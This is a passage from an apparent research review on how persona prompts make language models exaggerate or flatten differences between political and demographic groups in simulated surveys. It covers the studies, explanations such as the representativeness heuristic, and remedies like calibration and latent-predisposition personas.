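Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored between 0.96 and 0.98 for every group of personas, while real Germans grouped by ideology scored between 0.64 and 0.88. Most of the other models also had high scores that varied little from group to group, which Ball and colleagues interpret as weak differentiation. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-7B were exceptions and tended to score below the survey.

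A high index limits the distance between groups, because two groups that both spread their support almost evenly can't be far apart. But groups with a low index may be close together or far apart. Left-wing and right-wing personas could each give 60% of their support to a single party, and the index would be the same whether they chose the same party or different ones.

Stating ideology in the prompt can't explain why the German results differ, because the American studies that found exaggeration stated it too. Those studies usually also stated party, which the German prompts did not. The country itself is an unlikely explanation, since Suchecki and Florès found that profiles had far too much influence on the simulated answers of people from 28 European countries. Having six parties rather than two may matter, but nobody has isolated its effect. The two kinds of result may also be compatible,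 because a small difference inside a model can be enough to change which party it names.

### One identity, several signals

All these studies describe the group in words. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether other ways of signalling the same group have the same effect. In 14.8 million prompts, users asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2 for advice on health, salary or the law. The prompts signalled that a user was Black or White, male or female, through an explicit label, a first name or an earlier conversation. For race, the researchers also rewrote some questions in African American English.

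The right answers to the questions didn't depend on race or gender, so any gap between groups was an invented difference. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals of race produced gaps in opposite directions, with non-overlapping confidence intervals. The count for gender was also eight of nine. For example, when GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some signals of race made a positive answer more likely for Black users than for White users, and others made it less likely.

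The choice of signal mattered more than the choice of group. The researchers measured how each signal changed the answers to each prompt and correlated these changes. The changes for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the signal was the same, while the changes from different signals for the same group correlated at 0.66.

One reason is that the model may not infer the group from the signal in the prompt. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from a label, but only 9% to 36% of the time from a first name, depending on the list of names. Another is that signals carry information besides group membership. OLMo2 never classed a user as Black based on dialect, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its answers than in any other model's, so the wording of the question must have changed the answers without the model explicitly recognizing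 race.

A measured effect of being Black or female is therefore specific to the signal, task and model tested. A small gap when personas are identified by first name may mean only that the model did not infer race or gender from the name. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several signals and reporting the result for each, since an average could hide gaps in opposite directions.

Their models advised a user rather than answering as one, so the reversals may be more or less common in persona surveys. But political personas also depend on how the model is told about a person's politics. When Nudo and colleagues simulated X users, the simulated users became much more partisan when the model was given earlier posts than when it was given a stated leaning.

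### Questions that divide people

How much people disagree about a question also affects how well personas work. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on four surveys from the United States and Germany. From each survey, the researchers took the ten questions with the most varied human answers and the ten with the least varied. They gave each persona five attributes chosen for the question, then compared the overall distribution of simulated answers with the real one.

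Personas improved the match with people's answers on questions that divide people, but worsened it on questions where people largely agree. Fröhling and colleagues suggest that a model without a persona often gives the majority answer, so adding one brings useful variation to a divisive question but mostly noise to one with a clear majority. Earlier research on labelling tasks had suggested the opposite, with personas doing better where human judgements were consistent.

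Part of the pattern without personas follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to a yes-or-no question. On the study's measure, which runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), its error is 0.16 if 95% of people give that answer and 0.56 if half of them do. The model therefore scores much better when nearly everyone gives that answer, whatever it has learned about people.

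Public agreement on a question also limits how large the real gap between groups can be. If 95% of the public says yes, two groups of equal size can be at most 10 points apart (100% and 90%). A persona that moves the answer a long way on such a question exaggerates or invents a difference. When a question splits the public in half, the real gap can be large, so a model can understate it.

This doesn't mean that personas get group differences right on divisive questions, because the study measured only the fit for the whole population, where opposite errors for two groups can cancel out. The study also chose the persona attributes separately for each question. The best methods picked the attributes that best predicted the real answers, and these could be other attitudes, so the results don't show how well a standard list of demographic facts would do.

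### Political and other identities

The evidence for exaggeration is strongest for party and ideology, both of which Bang and colleagues stated in their prompts. The best evidence that other identities differ in this comes from Bisbee and colleagues, because they kept the model and the respondents the same. When they removed the political details, real differences almost vanished from the simulated ratings.

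Party gaps can be inflated for different reasons. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) compared real panelists with AI versions of them run on Claude Opus 4.6. In January 2026, 72% of real Republicans and 6% of real Democrats approved of President Trump's performance. The simulated figures were 88% and 7%, which made the simulated gap 1.23 times the real one. But in early 2025 the real figures were 84% and 10%, and the simulated gap is only 1.09 times as large as that earlier gap. Much of the exaggeration may therefore come from out-of-date information about Republicans.

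The same simulation probably understated the party gap on a newer issue. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that the simulation greatly underestimated how many Republicans accept face coverings for immigration officers. Republicans are likely to accept them more than Democrats do, and if so, this error would narrow the simulated gap between the parties.

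Persona prompts sometimes exaggerate differences for other identities. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, concludes that Pew's simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times the real one in American data and 2.5 times in the World Values Survey. The World Values Survey prompts included country, age, sex and education but not politics. Real people's views on government responsibility differed by less than 5 points between education levels, while the model's differed by 74.

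That example is too large to be chance, but the typical figures are less certain because the study simulated only about 100 people per question. If five groups of 20 people all had a true share of 50%, chance alone would put the highest and lowest groups about 26 points apart. The method also compares only the two most extreme groups, whereas *Necessary for What?* compared every pair with a clear real difference, so the two studies could reach opposite conclusions about the same simulated answers.

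*When Synthetic Users Fail* also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Some of these errors are near misses between groups with similar views, but a model that gets both the size of a difference and the order of the groups wrong has not exaggerated a real difference.

The evidence on education includes missing, reversed and hugely inflated gaps. For race, the result depends on the survey and, at least when models give advice, on how the prompt signals race. The evidence is least certain for gender, because real gender gaps are often small and few of these studies report a gap ratio for them. Fröhling and colleagues cite earlier work in which ideology influenced a persona's output most and gender least, but gender's weak influence is an error only where real men and women differ more than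 the simulated ones.

None of these studies directly compared the gaps for party, gender, education and race on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire or the Portrait Values Questionnaire. A direct comparison would give one model the same people and questions, add these attributes one at a time, and report the gap in scale points for each. The studies also didn't test whether a party gap persists when the prompt signals party in several ways, as Tonneau and colleagues did for race and gender.

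## Why do persona prompts exaggerate?

Researchers offer four main explanations, more than one of which can be true. Models may base answers on a group's distinctive traits, learn about the group from what outsiders write, treat a stated identity as an instruction, or favour likely answers because of their training. A full explanation also has to account for why models usually overstate the differences between political parties but often understate those between religions, age groups or levels of education.

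### Distinctive traits and common traits

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "representativeness heuristic" for the habit of judging a group by what is distinctive of it, even if few members have the trait. For example, many people think of Floridians as elderly. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) reports that only about 17% of Floridians are over 65, a somewhat larger share than in the rest of the country. Similarly, people associate the Irish with red hair, though only about 10% of them have it.

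Bordalo and colleagues measure how distinctive a trait is of group A, compared with group B, by the likelihood ratio

P(trait | A) / P(trait | B),

which is the share of A with the trait divided by the share of B with it. They assume that traits with a high ratio come to mind first and so get too much weight. In one version of their model,

imagined share of A = true share of A × ratio^θ,

with all the shares then rescaled to add up to 100%. When θ is 0, people imagine the group accurately. In the invented example below, θ is 0.5, so each share is multiplied by the square root of its ratio.

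| Answer | Liberals | Conservatives | Ratio | Conservatives as imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 0.44 | 5% |
| 2 | 28% | 18% | 0.64 | 13% |
| 3 | 37% | 37% | 1.00 | 32% |
| 4 | 15% | 27% | 1.80 | 31% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 5.00 | 19% |

The most distinctive conservative answer is 5, although only one conservative in ten gives it. The most common answer is 3, which doesn't distinguish the groups at all. The weighting nearly doubles the share of conservatives imagined to answer 5 and raises the conservative mean from 3.13 to 3.48. It also lowers the liberal mean from 2.55 to 2.32, so the gap doubles from 0.58 to 1.17.

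The standard deviation (SD) among conservatives hardly changes (1.07 to 1.08). If both groups' answers follow bell curves with the same SD, the weighting moves each mean away from the other by θ times the gap and leaves the SD unchanged. θ then equals the γ in the kernel-of-truth equation, and the gap ratio is 1 + 2θ. This version of the theory therefore predicts caricature without flattening. Another version, in which people forget the least distinctive answers altogether, predicts both. Someone who forgot that conservatives ever answer 1 or 2 would estimate their mean at 3.6 and underestimate their SD by about a third.

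Bordalo and colleagues tested the theory by showing people pictures of 25 girls, 13 in one colour of T-shirt and 12 in another, next to 25 boys. When the boys wore the same two colours in the same numbers, 35% of participants later named the rarer colour as the more common one. When the boys' rarer colour differed from the girls', so that each group had a colour of its own, 46% made this mistake. The girls' shirts were the same in both cases, so the comparison group must have caused the difference. The effect is not very robust, since it appeared in the predicted direction in only eight of the eleven samples tested with a version of this experiment.

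In 109 of 111 observations from the MFQ and the ANES, people overestimated the distance between the two political sides. The error tended to be larger when the answers at the conservative end of the scale were more distinctive. When asked how much it matters morally whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person, conservatives averaged 4.21 on a six-point scale, but people guessed 3.15. Low answers were the most distinctive of conservatives, though few conservatives gave them. On whether it can ever be right to kill a human being, the most distinctive conservative answer was also the most common, and the guess was only 0.09 points off.

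The evidence for language models is weaker. Jeoung and colleagues divided each party's error by a measure of how distinctive the most Republican answers to the question are. They averaged this ratio for each combination of six models, two parties and two questionnaires, and 21 of the 24 averages were positive. But a positive value shows only that the model moved the party away from its opponent. A model that added half a point to every party gap would also get positive values, however distinctive the answers were. If distinctiveness caused the error, the ratio should be similar from question to question, but in 22 of the 24 cases its standard deviation is larger than its average.

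A better test would change the comparison group, as the T-shirt experiment did. Bordalo and colleagues note that the Irish may seem red-haired compared with other Europeans but Catholic compared with the Scots. The evidence would be much stronger if a model portrayed conservatives differently depending on whether the prompt also mentioned liberals or libertarians. Jeoung and colleagues compared only Democrats and Republicans.

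### Text about a group and text by its members

Most text on the internet does not state the writer's race, gender or disability. When a text mentions "an Asian person", the writer may well not be Asian. Wang and colleagues argue that a model told to answer as a member of a group therefore tends to write what outsiders think of that group.

To test this, they collected two sets of human answers for each identity, one from members of the group and one from outsiders imitating them, and checked which set the models' answers resembled more. Six measures of similarity and four models gave 24 comparisons per identity on what life is like for the group, and 48 on two political questions. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers.

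| Persona | What life is like | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Member of Generation Z | no majority | 27 of 48 |
| Woman | no majority | 26 of 48 |

These counts are far higher than chance would produce, although the six measures partly overlap because they all describe the same texts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the affected groups are those that outsiders mention more often than members do. White people, for example, rarely remark on being White. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

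However, the effect doesn't appear for every identity or task. For the other eleven of the 16 identities, the models weren't closer to the outsiders in most comparisons on either kind of question. The effect was also absent from two annotation tasks, one in which people and models judged whether messages were offensive and one in which they rephrased messages positively. Identity made little difference to people's or personas' answers on these tasks, so there were few group differences to misrepresent.

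The researchers also replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because a name often appears next to text that the named person wrote. For Black personas, this usually brought the answers closer to those of real group members, which fits their explanation. But Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 usually failed to infer from a first name that a user was Black. If the models in this experiment also failed to infer race from the names, they may have answered as a person of no particular race.

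A model's answers can resemble an outsider's imitation of a group without exaggerating how the group differs from others. The test did not measure the distance between groups, and it included no political identities, for which exaggeration is best documented. Partisans write a lot about themselves, so a model has plenty of insiders' text to learn from.

Ordinary surveys are poorly suited to showing whether a model has learned a party's view of itself or outsiders' view of it, because outsiders know fairly well where liberals and conservatives stand. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, therefore used questions on which insiders and outsiders disagree. One was whether members of a party would undermine democracy to help their side. People tend to overestimate how willing the other party's members are to do this. Personas built with existing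 methods did not adequately reproduce such differences in perception.

Exaggeration also depends on whether a model is asked to respond as a persona or to predict how members of a group would respond. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini and a Llama model both tasks, then used a classifier to try to identify the group from the answers. For GPT-4o mini's predictions, the classifier was more than 90% accurate in several domains. The groups were also much easier to tell apart in the models' predictions than in people's. When the models responded as a persona, the classifier's accuracy was around chance in most domains. The models could evidently produce exaggerated descriptions of groups, but a persona prompt did not always elicit them. Jeoung and colleagues used third-person prompts, so their results may overstate how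 much models exaggerate when responding as a persona.

### A stated identity as an instruction

Surveys record people's positions, but usually not how much they care about them. A respondent may tick "Republican" and rarely think about politics, but a persona prompt turns that answer into "You are a Republican", which stays in the model's context for every question. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos suggest in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* that each statement in a persona therefore works as an instruction that is always active.

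One study built personas from respondents to the 2020 ANES and removed three kinds of political statement one after another: lists of what the person loves and hates, their party, and their 2020 vote. The personas kept their ideology (for example, "slightly liberal"), the issues they found important, their demographic details and their hobbies. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, and three other models gave similar results.

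With the full persona, the difference between partisans' ratings of their own party and the other party was 15 degrees larger than in the survey. If the real difference was close to the 55 degrees that Bisbee and colleagues found for 2016 and 2020, the gap ratio was about 1.3. Removing the love and hate lists brought the simulated difference down to the real one, and removing party and vote as well brought it below.

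The lists were unusually closely tied to this question because the researchers had derived them from the same thermometer. A persona "loved" whatever the respondent had rated at 90 or above and "hated" whatever they had rated at 10 or below. If a model turns "love" into 100 and "hate" into 0, it widens the gap between a respondent's ratings of 90 and 10 from 80 degrees to 100. The experiment therefore shows how a survey answer can become more extreme when researchers put it into words, but it is less informative about prompts that state only a party.

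Judgements of character depended on the party label. With full personas, every simulated Democrat called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats. Removing the love and hate lists made almost no difference, and the judgements softened only when the party label was also removed. The ANES has no comparable questions, so these answers can't be compared with human data, although real partisans are surely not unanimous.

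In a further experiment, up to 500 personas reposted messages and followed one another on a simulated version of Twitter. With full personas, hardly any followed a member of the other party. Michailidis and colleagues then added "You love soccer" to half the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half, to see whether a non-political statement would dilute the political ones, but political polarisation did not change. One such sentence is a small addition to a persona full of politics, so more non-political detail might still have an effect.

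The soccer statement began to divide the personas as the political statements were removed, though never as strongly as politics had. This supports the idea that the remaining statements have more influence when others are removed. It also suggests that a label can divide personas merely by being in the prompt, even if the model has learned no caricature of soccer fans. But real fans may also prefer each other's company, and the study has no data on that.

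Removing "You are a strong Republican" from a prompt removes both an instruction and information. To separate their effects, researchers have to give a model the same information less conspicuously. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment by Stereotyping* with 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They gave seven models each person's age, education, occupation and similar facts, either as a compact profile or spread through a conversation about careers or investments. The profile inflated the differences between groups in five models, and the conversation did so in two.

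The conversations also made the simulated people less typical of their groups. Zhong and colleagues measured how often a model's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the real person's own answers were. By chance, this would happen about half the time. For GPT-5.1, it happened 81% of the time with profiles and 32% with conversations, so with conversations the simulated people tended to be less typical than the real ones. GPT-5.1's answers also correlated less with the real people's answers when it was given conversations (0.54 to 0.57, compared with 0.61 for profiles). The conversations may have reduced the exaggeration partly by conveying less about the person.

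*Necessary for What?* found the opposite of exaggeration for many traits such as religion and education, even though the prompts stated them plainly. In the prompts that Bang and colleagues used, party was only one of six listed attributes, yet it came close to determining the simulated person's politics. A label probably works as an instruction only if the model has learned what it implies for the question, as "Republican" implies an answer on taxes and "married" does not. The instruction explanation can therefore account for how strongly a persona follows a label, but not for where the caricature comes from.

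Nudo and colleagues conclude from their simulated X users that exaggeration is a by-product of training and optimisation rather than of prompt design. But they compared finished models without varying the training, and their two prompts produced very different amounts of partisanship. Training may well determine how literally a model interprets its prompt, but its answers would still depend on the prompt's wording.

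### A preference for likely answers

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training that rewards likely text, although the evidence points more to post-training. We can work out the effects of a preference for likely answers whatever its source.

Suppose a model squares the probability of each answer a group might give and rescales the results. This makes likely answers more likely at the expense of unlikely ones. If the group's answers follow a bell curve, the mean stays the same and the SD falls to 71% of its original value. When this happens to two groups, the gap ratio is 1 and the spread ratio is 0.71, so the model flattens both groups without moving them apart. Weighting answers by distinctiveness instead moves the means and preserves the spread. A model that always gave the single most likely answer would erase the gap in the table of invented liberals and conservatives, because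 3 is the most common answer in both groups.

On yes-or-no questions, a preference for likely answers can widen a gap or narrow it. The next table, also invented, shows both cases.

| Real support in the two groups | Real gap | Gap after squaring | Gap if the model always gives the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 38 points | 100 points |
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | 5 points | 0 points |

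The gap between two groups' simulated answers widens when the groups' majorities are on opposite sides and shrinks when both groups strongly favour the same answer. This could partly explain why party gaps tend to be too large and many demographic gaps too small. Democrats and Republicans often have opposite majorities, while older and younger people, or people with more and less education, more often favour the same answer. Researchers could test this by comparing questions where the groups' majorities differ with questions where they agree.

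But a preference for likely answers can't fully explain the party gaps. Bang and colleagues drew their open models' answers at random, according to the probabilities the model gave each option, rather than taking the most likely answer. The parties were still too far apart. Training could have already distorted those probabilities, but then the spread should usually have fallen too. On one of the surveys, Qwen nearly doubled the party gap while keeping about nine tenths of the human spread. Some of that spread is probably noise, and on questions where many people choose the ends of the scale, favouring likely answers can also move the means apart. Even so, the explanation fits GPT-6.1-Sol, which lost more than half of the human spread, much better than it fits Qwen.

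Tuning may even narrow the gap between personas of different parties. Kang and colleagues argue that tuning replaces the many voices in a model's training text with a single voice that is often liberal, professional and cautious. If personas of both parties answered in that voice, their answers would become more alike.

### People exaggerate too

People also exaggerate political differences, though nobody tunes them to give likely answers. Graham and colleagues found this when they asked people to answer the MFQ as a typical liberal or conservative. Over the whole questionnaire, liberals imagined a gap about 2.4 times the real one, and conservatives imagined one about 1.6 times the real one. Hostility toward the other side isn't necessary for this error, since political moderates, who belong to neither side, still exaggerated the gap by a factor of about 1.4.

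Partisans misjudged their own side too. Liberals overestimated how much other liberals care about harm and fairness, and conservatives underestimated how much other conservatives do. Graham and colleagues suspect that people see themselves as less extreme than the typical member of their group. A model could therefore learn a caricature of either side from that side's own writing alone.

In the research that Bordalo and colleagues review, people exaggerate age and political differences more consistently than differences in race and gender, about which many studies find roughly accurate beliefs. Graham and colleagues suggest that people may hold back on race and gender to avoid appearing prejudiced, but feel free to exaggerate about politics. Developers train models to avoid offensive stereotypes, which might have a similar effect, but none of the experiments described here tests this.

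A model may simply have learned the political stereotypes that are common in human writing, without using any heuristic of its own. Copying does not fully explain the exaggeration, though, because models and people make different errors. For example, people greatly underestimated conservatives' concern about harm, but GPT-4 overestimated it.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* compares the errors of people and a model on the same questions. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer as a typical Democrat or Republican, without scripting its opinions. They measured its position on a 1-to-5 scale using six items about buying environmentally friendly products, then compared it with the answers of 500 real partisans.

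| | Real partisans | Chatbot | Chatbot's error, in SDs | Other party's error, in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 3.08 | 0.61 | 1.49 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 4.58 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

The Democratic and Republican chatbots were 1.49 points apart, about 3.5 times the 0.42-point gap between real Democrats and Republicans. Yet the Republican chatbot was less than half as far off about Republicans as Democrats were. Democrats thought the average Republican opposed green products, while the chatbot placed Republicans just above the midpoint of the scale. If GPT-4o had learned about Republicans only from what Democrats believe, it should have placed them much lower.

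The Democratic chatbot, by contrast, was less accurate than Republicans' own beliefs about Democrats. Both sides still guessed the other's answers better after talking to the other side's chatbot for ten minutes. Democrats improved by 0.71 standard deviations and Republicans by 0.22. The Republicans' improvement is surprising because the Democratic chatbot's answers were more extreme than Republicans had expected from Democrats. The researchers measured the chatbots' positions separately from the conversations, so the chatbots may have been less extreme in conversation than on the scale.

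## What reduces the exaggeration?

Rewording the prompt removes at most a little over half of the excess distance between simulated parties, and it can make each party's members even more alike. Adjusting the answers to match published survey results removes all of the excess, but only because those results already contain the correct distance. Giving a model transcripts of long interviews with real people, or training it on real people's answers, brings the broadest improvements, but the simulated public is still too uniform and too ideological.

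### Warning the model about stereotypes

Jeoung and colleagues had models place the American parties on a scale and tried three additions to the prompt. The awareness prompt explained the representativeness heuristic before the question. The reasoning prompt asked for reasons. The feedback prompt gave the model its first answer and the explanation of the heuristic, and the model then revised its answer. The idea came from research showing that people can often correct such judgements once they know about the heuristic.

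To compare the prompts, the researchers took the answer that was most distinctive of Republicans in the model's output and calculated

κ = (model's share of Republicans giving it / model's share of Democrats giving it) / real share of Republicans giving it.

κ is high when a model treats an answer as typically Republican although few real Republicans give it. An accurate model would not have a κ of 0 or 1, however. Among the invented conservatives used above to explain the heuristic, the answer 5 has a ratio of 5.0 and a share of 10%, which makes κ 50 with no exaggeration at all. The value to aim for is therefore the one calculated from real answers, in the last column.

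| | Original prompt | Awareness | Reasoning | Feedback | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ANES | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4, MFQ | 157.4 | 47.9 | 48.9 | 18.5 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, ANES | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MFQ | 19.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 10.0 | 23.3 |

All three prompts greatly lowered GPT-4's κ. They made little difference to Qwen's, except for the feedback prompt on moral questions. The awareness prompt raised Llama 3 8B's κ on the ANES from 10.8 to 16.9.

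A lower κ doesn't mean that the gap between the parties is right. Suppose a model answers 7 in 60% of its runs about Republicans and 2% of its runs about Democrats, while 20% of real Republicans answer 7. The ratio of the model's two rates is 30, and κ is 150. If a new prompt raises the 2% to 6%, κ falls to 50, but the Democrats' average on a seven-point scale rises by no more than 0.24 points. Qwen's κ on the MFQ was below the human value even before any warning, yet the model placed Republicans too far from Democrats by 0.9 times the real gap.

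The prompts need no survey data, although calculating κ does. Jeoung and colleagues tried the prompts only on descriptions of the parties, not on personas.

Bang and colleagues tested a diversity instruction, in which they reminded persona-prompted models that real people often hold mixed views and told them to answer as individuals rather than typical group members. The party gap shrank in all seven combinations of model and survey. For example, it fell from 1.84 to 1.51 times the human gap for Qwen on the CEK survey and from 2.23 to 1.65 times for GPT-6.1-Sol. The instruction removed between a fifth and just over half of the excess over the human gap.

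The reminder about mixed views also reduced the spread within parties in every combination, the opposite of its intended effect. GPT-6.1-Sol's spread ratio fell from 0.41 to 0.33, and every Gemma persona gave the same answer on whether an atheist should be allowed to teach. The reminder may have moved every persona toward the same moderate position. Because the gap between parties and the spread within them shrank together, the share of variance explained by party hardly improved (from 7.6 to 6.7 times the human share for GPT-6.1-Sol).

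### Names instead of labels

When Wang and colleagues replaced labels with names, the answers of Black personas usually moved closer to those of real group members. They used two names each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Llama 2's Black male personas were an exception, and names helped White personas less. The experiment did not measure the gap between groups, so it doesn't show that names correct an exaggerated one.

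Names carry information besides race. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, note that Americans tend to associate typically African American names with lower social status and a criminal record. A model may have learned the same associations. They recommend using many different names and adding other details in realistic combinations, so that the model has less to fill in. This requires no survey answers, but it does little to reduce political caricature, since few names reveal a person's party.

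### Adjusting the answers to published results

Survey organisations routinely publish the overall results for each question and a breakdown by party. Bang and colleagues used both to calibrate simulated answers. For each question, they moved answers up or down the scale until the simulated distribution matched the human one. They kept the personas in the same order from liberal to conservative, although some could end up tied.

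Calibrating each party separately gave simulated Democrats and Republicans the human averages, so the excess gap disappeared by construction. On the GSS, every method calibrated this way had a gap ratio between 1.01 and 1.03, including the sampler that used no language model.

Calibration adjusts one question at a time, so it can't correct which opinions occur together. Suppose 40% of real Republicans break with their party on climate and 40% on veterans' care, and the two are unrelated, so 16% do both. In the simulation, only 10% break with the party on each issue, and they are the same personas both times. Calibration raises each figure to 40% by changing the answers of the personas closest to dissenting. If those are also the same personas on both issues, each question now has the correct total, but 40% of the simulated Republicans dissent on both issues instead of 16%.

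In the CEK survey, before calibration, Qwen's answers on different issues were 1.73 times as strongly correlated as people's. Matching the overall results lowered this ratio to 1.54, and matching the party breakdown lowered it to 1.21. For Gemma, the ratios were 2.80, 2.43 and 2.03.

Calibration by party therefore requires knowing how each party answered the question, which is what a simulated survey is supposed to estimate. The method would be more useful if a correction made with old data carried over to something new, such as people's reactions to a message. Bang and colleagues tested this with news-style texts on subjects such as crime and health care, fitting the correction to simulated people who had read none of the texts. Reading the texts moved real people's opinions on the subject by 0.10 standard deviations on average. It moved Qwen's personas by 0.64 without calibration and 0.69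 with it, so calibrating the starting opinions did not make the reactions more realistic.

### Adding randomness or a life story

Raising a model's temperature makes its answers more random. If *p* is the probability of an answer, temperature *T* changes it to

new probability ∝ p^(1/T),

and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. For three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 2 gives 42%, 32% and 26%. Temperatures below 1 have the opposite effect, known as sharpening. At 0.15, the same answers get about 97%, 3% and 0.2%.

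Noise weakens the correlations between issues just as real variety would, so Bang and colleagues compared each method's test-retest reliability with that of the CEK respondents, who had answered again after ten days. They also sharpened several personas until those personas were about as consistent as people. The table shows Qwen's results after calibration by party, as ratios to the human value.

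| Persona | Correlation across issues | Test-retest reliability | Correlation after sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 1.21 | 0.52 | 1.66 |
| Higher temperature | 0.86 | 0.34 | – |
| Diversity instruction | 1.06 | 0.44 | 1.59 |
| First-person backstory | 0.86 | 0.33 | 1.86 |
| Life story written by the model | 1.02 | 0.43 | 1.65 |

The life-story method made the personas less predictable but did not give them settled opinions. Its correlations alone look almost perfect, but once the personas answer consistently, the exaggeration returns and is about as large as with the plain profile.

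Across all the remedies, reliability was 33% to 59% of the human level. The plain profile reached only 52%, so the remedies don't explain the whole shortfall. Anyone who used such personas to study how opinions change would be badly misled. Over the ten days, real people crossed the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases, while the simulated people, to whom nothing had happened, did so in 15% to 18%.

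Not every model shows this instability. At a higher temperature, Gemma's personas stayed at 90% of human reliability, and their correlations fell only slightly, from 2.03 to 1.92. GPT-6.1-Sol's personas were at least as consistent as people. The excess correlation is easy to see in these models because less noise obscures it.

Backstories can also narrow or widen the party gap. With only the overall results calibrated, Qwen's gap on the HM survey was 1.52 times the human one for plain profiles, 1.26 for life stories and 1.64 for first-person backstories. Another method, Anthology, generates life stories without any profile and then assigns each respondent the one that fits best. Its personas answer from the story alone, and their party gap was 0.53 times the human one. Removing an explicit party label from the prompt can thus turn exaggeration into understatement, as it did in the thermometer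 experiments.

Kang and colleagues had more success with much longer stories. They asked base models open-ended interview questions and collected about 41,000 invented life histories averaging 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. Without this check, the simulated answers were much further from the human ones. Longer stories also worked better than shorter ones.

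The test measured how much higher partisans rate their own party than its opponents rate it, on traits such as morality and intelligence. For the Democratic Party, the gap was 1.63 points among real people. Mixtral 8x22B produced a gap of 0.55 when the prompt only described the person and 1.26 when it included a long story in interview form. The long stories therefore brought an understated gap closer to the human one, but they might not shrink an exaggerated gap.

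The same study also tested GPT-4o with a different method, based on written reflections about the person. Its gap was also 1.26, but its standardised difference was 3.6, compared with 2.2 for people, so the spread among its personas must have been about half the human spread. Mixtral's spread was about a quarter larger than the human spread. Neither method needs interviews with real people, but the researchers need the respondents' demographic details to match stories to them.

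### Giving each persona lasting differences

If noise can't replace disagreement, simulated people need differences that persist from one question to the next. The method that Bang and colleagues propose, Latent-Predisposition Personas (LPP), creates them in four steps:

1. For each persona, a program draws a level of political engagement (25% high, 35% middling, 40% low) and rates six values, such as tradition and security, as not very, somewhat or very important. It then draws a deviation from the persona's usual politics on every issue in the survey. Highly engaged personas have no deviations. Those with middling engagement have none on 48% of issues, and those with low engagement on only 19%.
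2. The prompt states these traits along with the usual profile, and the model gives a probability for each answer. One persona is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics, leans somewhat conservative on climate for a Democrat and is noticeably more liberal than most Democrats on regulating banks.
3. Sharpening at a temperature of 0.15 makes each persona answer consistently.
4. Calibration matches the answers to published results, either overall or by party.

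Less engaged personas deviate more, which follows Converse's account of public opinion. Each persona keeps its deviations, so the less engaged ones are unusual but consistent.

The researchers compared all the methods at 90% of human reliability so that none would benefit from noise. The next table shows how far the correlations between questions were from the human ones, so lower is better. The figures are comparable only within a row. The first column gives the error between two samples of real people.

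| Survey and model | Two human samples | LPP | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEK, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| GSS, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| HM, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| CEK, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| GSS, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| HM, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

LPP had the lowest error in all six rows. Its lead was clear on the CEK and the GSS but less certain on the HM survey. Its excess over the human samples was 18% to 66% smaller than the best alternative's.

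Two control experiments help explain the gain. When the researchers replaced the predispositions with hobbies and routines, the error on the CEK with Qwen was 2.10, so longer prompts alone don't help. When they skipped the prompt and applied the deviations directly to the answers, Qwen's error was 1.74, almost as low as with the full method, but Gemma's was 2.46. Much of the benefit for Qwen therefore comes from the added differences themselves rather than from any information about people encoded in the model.

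LPP helped less with GPT-6.1-Sol. With only the overall results calibrated, its error was 2.47, compared with 3.91 for the best alternative. With results by party, LPP did worse than the best alternative (2.22 against 1.91). GPT-6.1-Sol applied each stated deviation to every question on the issue, which made its answers on the same issue about twice as strongly correlated as people's.

LPP without the party breakdown doesn't reliably correct the party gap either. Its gap ratio on the CEK was 1.12 with Qwen and 1.15 with Gemma. On the other two surveys it was between 0.65 and 0.83, so the method overcorrected.

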